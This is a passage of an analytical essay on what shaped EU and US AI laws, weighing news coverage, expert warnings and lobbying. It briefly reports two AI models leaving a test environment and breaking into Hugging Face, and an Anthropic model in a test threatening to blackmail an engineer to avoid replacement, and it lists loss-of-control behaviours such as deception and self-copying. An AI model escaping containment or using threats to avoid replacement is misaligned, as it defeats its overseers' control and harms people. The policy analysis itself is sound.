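Under the Act, a *general-purpose AI model* is one that can perform many different tasks, such as a large language model. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme AI risks, urged the EU to regulate general-purpose systems, which may have helped to put them on the agenda. National governments raised the subject in the Council a year before ChatGPT was released. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text dated 29 November, left developers of these systems largely free of obligations and instead placed responsibility on companies that adapted them for high-risk uses. The governments' first response was therefore close to the opposite of what the institute wanted.

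Governments changed their minds during 2022. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the Council adopted its position unanimously that December. It wanted to apply an adapted version of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be used for high-risk purposes. Ministers adopted the text days after ChatGPT came out, but the release could not have prompted its wording, because the text was dated 25 November, five days before the release.

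The European Parliament adopted its position on the Act in June 2023, when AI was getting heavy news coverage. Under its text, developers of "foundation models" would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative AI would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

Experts had also issued warnings by then. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Twelve members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who were working on the Act, including its two lead negotiators, replied in April. They called some of the letter alarmist but agreed with its central message, and promised rules for powerful general-purpose AI. The reply is good evidence that the letter added to the pressure for such rules,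 though Parliament was already discussing them before the letter appeared.

In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in her annual address to Parliament. This proves that the warning had reached the top of the EU's executive, but not that it changed any clause of the Act. The pause letter and the extinction statement had both been major news stories. News organisations helped to deliver the experts' warnings to politicians in 2023, whereas in the argument from precedent the news and the experts are competing influences.

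Companies and governments then tried to weaken the rules. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes overt lobbying by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, to exempt open-source developers such as the French company Mistral. It also lists large technology companies and LAION, a German non-profit that supports open-source AI, among the lobbyists. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, also opposed strict rules for foundation models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first, and the negotiations nearly broke down.

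On 9 December 2023, negotiators agreed on a compromise that kept binding rules for all general-purpose models instead of the self-regulation France and Germany had proposed. It reserved the strictest rules for the most powerful models and excused most open-source models from some of the paperwork. The open-source exemption is close to what Macron had asked for, although many independent researchers wanted it too.

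### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Unless the model is open-source, the developer must also supply technical documentation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the current text of the law, sets out further duties for developers of models with *systemic risk*. These developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect their models from theft and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

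The law presumes that a model is capable enough to fall under these duties if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the operations used in training is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of *tokens* (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 is about 10^25. By the same formula, GPT-3, the leading language model when the Commission was writing its proposal, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

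A company can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable. Both provisions matter because computing power is only a rough measure of danger. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. When negotiators chose the threshold, probably only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini exceeded it. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it.

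The Act does not mention extinction. Its recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, give examples of systemic risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, problems of keeping AI under human control, discrimination and disinformation. They also mention a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city", which would be a catastrophic risk under many definitions but not an existential one. Researchers nevertheless think that several of the listed dangers could lead to extinction.

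### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves open how a company should assess these risks. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to fill the gap in July 2025, after independent experts had drafted it with comments from companies, campaigners and governments. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and companies that sign must always assess four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
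- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

For loss of control, companies have to consider whether a model might deceive people, resist changes to its goals, seek power, copy itself or improve itself without supervision. The procedure is the same for all four dangers. Before release, a company describes how the danger could arise, tests the model for the relevant abilities and tendencies, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with limits it set in advance, allowing a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. It sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and usually has to let outside evaluators test the model too. If a model copies its own weights (the numbers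 that define it) out of the company's control, the company must file a first report within five days.

The Code's weak point is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. Its legal value is also limited. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, only formal European standards give a company a presumption that it complies with the law. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

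Experts who feared extinction helped write the Code. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk. The first drafts also required companies to assess large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of further risks for companies to consider, and several MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested. The final Code still requires companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but it does not put discrimination back on the compulsory list. The drafters' reasons are unclear. They may have judged discrimination less severe, or given way to companies that wanted a shorter list. Either way, a present harm lost priority to extreme ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that news coverage determined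 the EU's priorities.

### Delays and a new ban

The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendments took effect on 27 July. Rules for AI in areas such as hiring, education and policing will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, originally due in August 2027, will apply from 2 August 2028.

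*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the official reasons. Technical standards were not ready and governments had been slow to set up national authorities, so companies would have faced unnecessary costs. Europe's standards bodies did miss deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI.

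Economic policy also influenced the amendments. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents them as part of a campaign for European competitiveness. In July 2025, more than 40 large European companies had asked for a two-year delay to the rules for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. They got most of the delay they wanted for high-risk uses but none for general-purpose models. Some critics of the Act wanted it loosened further. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk AI systems, and that the amendments were more cosmetic than real and only gave Brussels more time.

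The Omnibus also added a ban on "nudification" tools, which are AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A similar ban covers child sexual abuse material. Companies may not offer a system intended for either purpose. They are also responsible if a system foreseeably and repeatably produces such material and they have not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Professional users may not use any AI system to make it. Euronews (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

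This ban is the Act's clearest example of a rule that followed the news. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include it. Early in 2026 there was an outcry over sexual images of real people that Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had produced without their consent. MEPs proposed the ban in March, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and governments accepted it in May. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the agreement to the outrage over Grok. The regulation doesn't name Grok but cites the "widespread use" of such systems since 2024.

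News coverage probably sped up the ban, but legislators had reason to act without any exaggeration. The apps had real victims, and the EU had already told its members in 2024 to make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime. According to the European Parliament, Michael McNamara, one of its two lead negotiators on the Omnibus, justified the ban by saying that the apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women". The negotiators also postponed protection against biased hiring tools, which harm real people too but had caused no comparable scandal.

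### What applies in December 2026

The ban on nudification tools has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Since August 2026, chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI, and people who publish deepfakes have had to label them. Most of the rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet.

Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests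 for information*.

Incidents relevant to the rules on extreme risks soon followed. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the original Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent incidents. It also describes an open letter whose signatories want the EU to check companies' claims instead of relying on them. The Commission was reacting to news of these incidents, but with powers that legislators had created before they happened.

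### Matching provisions to causes

The table separates influences that documents or participants confirm from events that merely happened at a suitable time.

| Provision | Main harms | Documented influence | Coincidence in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk rules | Discrimination, unsafe products | Expert guidelines, consultation, product-safety law | Exam protests in England |
| Copyright duties for general-purpose models | Unlicensed use of creative work | Parliament's 2023 position | Coverage of ChatGPT |
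| Systemic-risk rules | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Pause letter, French lobbying for exemptions | Extinction statement |
| The Code's four compulsory risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Bengio and other expert drafters | None needed |
| Delay to high-risk rules | Postpones protection from present harms | Missing standards, competitiveness policy | Companies' request for a pause |
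| Ban on nudification tools | Sexual abuse | Spread of the tools, reported outrage over Grok | None needed |

The influences in the third column were not necessarily decisive. MEPs acknowledged the pause letter, for example, but might have written much the same rules without it. Events in the fourth column may also have mattered. Companies rarely know exactly which of their requests changed a draft, and officials have little reason to publicize it.

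The argument from precedent is stronger when applied to how much of the law covers each kind of risk than to what caused the law. Most of the Act's clauses deal with present harms or defective products, and existential risk appeared in only about 7% of the news articles that reported an AI harm. But these two facts may not be connected. The high-risk rules came from earlier legal and ethical work, and the news sample began in 2022 and included little from outside the English-speaking press. The provisions on extreme risks are fewer, but they took effect earlier and were not affected by the delay.

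### What the public wanted

Legislators could also have been following voters. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026). Germany, with 2,010 respondents, was the only EU member, so the results can't represent Europeans as a whole.

Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare and chose the one they preferred. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, which means they chose safety-first proposals about 56% of the time and innovation-first ones about 44%. The preference for safety was among the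 strongest in Germany, where people also preferred government control and international rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the EU's approach comes closest to what the public wants. The German result is some evidence that the 2026 delay, which the Commission justified partly by competitiveness, did not come from public demand. But nobody asked respondents about waiting for technical standards, and someone who puts safety first might accept a delay if the alternative is rules that companies don't know how to follow.

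The study can't show whether Germans would put extinction ahead of discrimination, because "safety" could mean protection from either. A third of the choices also concerned warfare, and the Act exempts AI systems that are only for military use. The study does provide one clue to why legislators and voters might differ. Most legislators come from the group with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs. Across the seven countries, that group still favoured safety over innovation, but less strongly than everyone else did.

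## AI laws in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Congress and the states have instead passed separate laws on separate harms, which makes it easier to see what kinds of bill succeed. Some bills on heavily reported harms passed and others failed, and the same was true of bills on extreme risks, so news coverage did not decide the outcome. How much a bill required of AI companies was a better predictor of whether it passed than the harm it addressed.

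### Intimate deepfakes

In 2023 a student in Aledo, Texas, used existing software to turn innocent photographs of schoolmates into fake nudes, then posted them on Snapchat. My Privacy Blog's *The Take It Down Act* traces the federal law of the same name to this case. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in June 2024. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

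The federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a real or AI-generated intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. An AI-generated image is covered only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one. If the victim is an adult, the publisher must also have intended or caused psychological, financial or reputational harm. The maximum prison term is two years, or three if the victim is a child. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This duty has applied since 19 May 2026, according to Mondaq.

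One injured person is therefore enough to meet the harm threshold. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, and Meta and Google supported it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the removal rule, arguing that platforms would delete lawful images rather than check them within 48 hours. Companies that build AI models had little reason to object, because the duties fall on people who publish images and on the platforms that host them.

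### Companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, also began with identifiable victims. In 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made the chatbot and testified for the bill at several hearings. In August 2025 the bill's author wrote to every member of the state legislature after learning of the death of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whom ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged to end his life.

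The bill's author, the Democratic state senator Steve Padilla, openly acknowledged the role of the news. His office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* states that the dangers had become apparent "as stories of disastrous outcomes mount in the media". The Senate passed the bill 33 to 3 and the Assembly passed it 59 to 1. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025.

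The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it is. Companies must have a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For users known to be children, they must also give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

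An earlier version also required regular independent audits. The California Legislature's analysis of that version lists the American Academy of Pediatrics in California and the campaign group Common Sense Media as supporters, and an industry coalition led by the trade association TechNet as opponents. Common Sense Media and another group withdrew their support shortly before the final vote because they thought negotiators had weakened the bill.

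They preferred AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. Its author, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that outcry over the chatbot cases had helped it pass the Assembly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. When Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, saying the stricter bill might amount to a total ban on children's use of these products.

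Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that two trade groups, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, had come to support SB 243 as an alternative to the stricter bill. CCIA (2025) had led a coalition that asked Newsom to veto the stricter bill, arguing that its definitions were vague and its standards for what a company should know were unreasonable. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign.

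### The veto of SB 1047

California's first attempt to regulate extreme AI risks was SB 1047, which the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models whose training cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's computing threshold. The bill concerned "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused by weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure or AI acting largely on its own.

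Before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut it down. They would have had to hire independent auditors, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company whose model caused death or serious damage could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

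Experts disagreed about the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, supported it, while Andrew Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. After the veto, the group's counsel warned that catastrophic threats might materialise quickly, according to a California State Senate press release.

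Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that regulating only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a risky setting and lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He contrasted it with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Elsewhere in the message, he listed deepfakes, misinformation, privacy, infrastructure and disruption to jobs as current risks.

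This is the best direct evidence for the argument from precedent in any of these cases. Twelve days before the veto, at a technology conference in San Francisco, Newsom had also distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and said that he couldn't solve for everything. But in the veto message he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that safety protocols must be adopted. He asked three academics to lead a group to study the most powerful models. One of them, Li, had opposed the bill.

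### SB 53

The group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener turned some of its recommendations into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, two weeks before he signed the chatbot law. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as a response to the experts' report and to the federal government's failure to act.

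SB 53 requires disclosure and leaves decisions about release to the companies. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers of models above the training threshold, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

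A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. An airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and the Delphi panel's example of a catastrophe was a million deaths, 20,000 times the law's threshold. The definition covers extinction, but also events far smaller than most people who fear extinction have in mind. Sixty suicides after separate conversations with a chatbot would probably not qualify, because they would not be a single incident.

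The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) is a staff analysis that legislators had before the final vote. It cites the 2023 extinction statement and the International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts wrote under Bengio's leadership. It describes a test in which one of Anthropic's models threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It also describes an "evidence dilemma": acting early on weak evidence may prove unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave too little time. Its historical precedent, taken from the experts' report, is the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about lung cancer. Tobacco fits the claim that AI experts are more worried than the public better than nuclear power or GM food does, because tobacco insiders knew about a danger that the public did not.

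According to the same analysis, legislators tried to satisfy opponents by dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, partly because it would formalise what leading companies already did and stop competitors from cutting back on safety disclosures. Other supporters included trade unions and groups concerned with existential risk. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted further amendments.

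### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) describes it as inspired by SB 1047. The version legislators first passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

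The sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, justified the law with expert warnings. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) cites the International AI Safety Report on biological attacks, hacking and loss of control, and quotes Bores saying that New York was "seeing around the corner". Global Relay reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry, called an earlier version of the bill "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic".

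Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists, who argued that companies needed uniform rules, had negotiated changes to bring the bill closer to SB 53. The sponsors won stronger incident reporting.

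The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer prohibits the release of dangerous models. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, which lowers the casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50 and so covers more events, but it requires companies to do less about those risks. Maximum fines fell by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept some stricter rules, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a dedicated office that can write regulations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

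| Measure | Main duties | Harm threshold | What preceded it | Main supporters | Main critics | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take It Down Act | Don't publish intimate images without consent; remove them within 48 hours | One person | Aledo deepfakes | Both parties, Meta, Google | Digital rights groups | Law, 2025 |
| SB 243 | Disclose that a chatbot is AI; have a suicide protocol; protect children | One person | Deaths of Setzer and Raine | Bereaved parents; later, some trade groups | TechNet; child-safety groups that wanted more | Law, 2025 |
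| SB 1047 | Prevent critical harm; hire auditors; don't release unreasonably dangerous models | Mass casualties or $500 million | Experts' warnings | Bengio, Hinton, AI safety groups | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Li, Ng | Vetoed, 2024 |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion | Experts' report to Newsom | Anthropic, unions, AI safety groups | Technology trade groups | Law, 2025 |
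| RAISE Act, as amended | As SB 53, with faster reporting and a new regulator | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion | International AI Safety Report, SB 53 | Gounardes, Bores | Technology lobbyists, Leading the Future | Law, 2025; amended 2026 |

### How typical these laws are

Five measures are too few to represent American AI legislation. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025, and most had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. By the end of 2024, 24 states had regulated deepfakes, according to Stanford University's AI Index. By the end of 2025, only California and New York had passed laws on catastrophic risk from the most powerful models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* names Utah, New York, California and Maine among the states that introduced or passed chatbot bills in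 2025, the first year in which several states did so.

California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Only SB 53 was aimed at catastrophic risk, or less than 8% of the total. That is similar to existential risk's 7% share of the news articles that reported an AI harm, but also within the 6% to 13% of coverage that experts' stated concerns would justify. The proportion of laws therefore can't show whether legislators were following the news or the experts. It also gives a law on one narrow use of AI the same weight as one that covers every major developer.

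### The federal executive

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered both extreme risks and present harms. It required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their plans and safety-test results to the government. It also directed federal agencies to address discrimination, privacy, fraud and the effects of AI on workers. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and had become more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Fiction, as well as news and expert advice, may therefore have influenced the order.

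Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and three days later ordered agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The Republican platform had promised the repeal, saying the order hindered innovation. In Paris that February, Vice-President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

Republicans in the House then tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. On 11 December 2025 (JD Supra, *From Transparency to Oversight*), Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Skadden warned in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the Justice Department might challenge it. Davis Wright Tremaine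 reports that in 2026 the administration also published a policy framework calling for federal law to override state AI laws, including those that regulate "AI development".

The December 2025 order directed officials to draft legislation overriding state AI laws, except those on child safety, on data centres and other computing infrastructure, and on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The exception for child safety fits the argument from precedent, since harm to children gets sympathetic coverage. It also fits a simpler motive, to avoid slowing AI companies, because a rule about reminding teenagers to take a break slows a company much less than a rule about how it develops its models.

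As of December 2026, the United States has no general federal AI law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January. An executive order can't override it or New York's RAISE Act; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Congress's plans have become harder to predict since the extinction warnings in September.

### What predicts success

The table below adds AB 1064 and the first version of the RAISE Act to the other measures and sorts them all by type of harm and by what they required of AI companies.

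| | Disclosure, basic precautions or removal of content | Broad duty to prevent harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Present harms** | Take It Down Act: passed. SB 243: passed | AB 1064: vetoed |
| **Catastrophic risk** | SB 53: passed. RAISE Act as amended: passed | SB 1047: vetoed. First RAISE Act: replaced before it took effect |

The news explanation predicts that the bills in the top row should succeed and those in the bottom row should fail. This is correct for the Take It Down Act, SB 243, SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, but wrong for AB 1064, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Sorting the bills by what they demanded of companies matches all seven outcomes. This should not count as strong confirmation, because the sorting was done after the results were known, the two versions of the RAISE Act are not independent, and Newsom decided four of the seven cases. But AB 1064 is a serious problem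 for the news explanation, because it failed even though it concerned the deaths of children whose stories had been in the press for months.

Newsom's record also casts doubt on one of his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He objected that it covered only the largest models, then signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. The experts he appointed had cautioned against thresholds based on company size, and trade groups quoted that warning when they sought amendments to SB 53. So SB 1047's narrow scope can't have been decisive. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 had no audits, no ban on release and much smaller penalties, and a group of experts had endorsed its general approach.

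Company lobbying explains this pattern well. Legislators removed independent audits from both SB 243 and SB 53, and the concessions listed in the Assembly analysis are direct evidence that they weakened SB 53 in response to its opponents. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, SB 53's largest fine for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. But lobbying did not stop either law. Companies also disagreed with each other, as Anthropic supported SB 53 while TechNet, which it belongs to, wanted changes. Claims that companies spent millions against AB 1064 and the RAISE Act come from the bills' supporters, who have reason to emphasise their opponents' strength.

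Competition with China is a more convincing explanation of federal policy. Trump described a race with adversaries in his December 2025 order, and Vance made a similar case for speed in his speech. But this competition explains the California bills poorly. In his veto message, Newsom mentioned California's own AI companies but not China. He signed SB 53 eight months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones, when fear of Chinese competition was greater than at the time of the veto. Opponents of SB 53 cited DeepSeek to argue that the bill covered too few companies, because a small developer can build a powerful model.

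Deadlock in Congress helps explain why states took the lead. Newsom's office cited it as a reason for SB 53, and Anthropic wrote that AI would not wait for "consensus in Washington". Yet the same Congress passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously. Deadlock therefore mainly affects contested subjects, and it can't explain why they are contested.

Identifiable victims make a law easier to write and to support. The person in a deepfake can point to the image, and a platform can delete it. Someone injured by a chatbot can sue under SB 243. Nobody has yet died in the kind of incident that SB 53 is meant to prevent, so legislators had no established way to specify what a company must do, and they required plans and reports instead. The RAISE Act expressly creates no right for individuals to sue. However, this explains the form of the laws better than why they were enacted. AB 1064 also had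 identifiable victims, but its standard of what a chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of doing would have been as hard to apply as SB 1047's standard of unreasonable risk.

Padilla and Bauer-Kahan both acknowledged that news coverage influenced the chatbot bills. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) shows that interest in the subject lasted, as another chatbot bill had passed the Senate 38 to 0 before its Assembly hearing in July 2026. But the Senate had passed SB 53, a bill on catastrophic risk, by a similar margin of 37 to 0, and the legislators who wrote the catastrophic risk laws justified them with expert reports. Reported deaths put chatbots on the agenda and expert warnings put catastrophic risk there, while negotiations with industry strongly affected how strict the resulting laws were.

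## The extinction warnings of September 2026

Up to 2024, existential risk appeared in about 7% of the news articles that reported an AI harm. In September 2026, existential risk became one of the main news stories in the United States and Britain within days. If news coverage determines what people worry about and what legislators do, public worries and legislators' actions should have changed afterwards, so the episode is a rough test of the argument from precedent.

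### A week of warnings

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied the next day that he and his colleagues really believed AI could kill everyone. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that he put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. That is about 1% a year, roughly twenty times the yearly rate implied by the median answer in Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers. It is one person's estimate, and researchers who choose to work on alignment are probably more worried than most.

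According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Coxon then told the BBC on 12 September that people building AI were "genuinely frightened", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay the same day calling for AI companies to pace their progress. The post adds that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Charles (2026), in *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job*, reports that Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also quit with a warning that AI could "kill us all".

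Large news organisations covered the warnings. *The Guardian* assessed them on 9 September and quoted both sceptics and believers. One sceptic, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, called Terminator scenarios a distraction from real issues. On American public radio, Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, said fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the previous week. Local television stations carried *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), and CBS News ran *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* at the end of the month. A Pakistani newspaper ran a Turkish news agency's report on an American poll about the subject.

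These examples show that the story spread widely, but not what share of AI coverage it made up. Nobody appears to have published a count of extinction stories before and after 8 September to compare with the 7% figure. The closest evidence is an October report that American online searches for "super intelligence" had tripled (Cawley 2026, *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*). But President Trump had begun using that phrase as a new name for AI in general, so many people may have been looking up the name rather than the danger.

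### What Americans believed beforehand

In October 2025, before the warnings, 53% of US adults in a Yahoo News/YouGov survey said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control. YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults online from 23 to 27 October (Android Central, 2025).

It is unclear how seriously respondents meant these answers. In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% of the sample must have called both futures likely, since 63% and 61% add up to 124%. The two answers seem to conflict, because an AI too advanced to control would presumably surpass humans in some important way. Some respondents probably chose "somewhat likely" for any future they could imagine.

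Voters also gave the subject little priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters by *The Argument*, an American magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI out of their top two.

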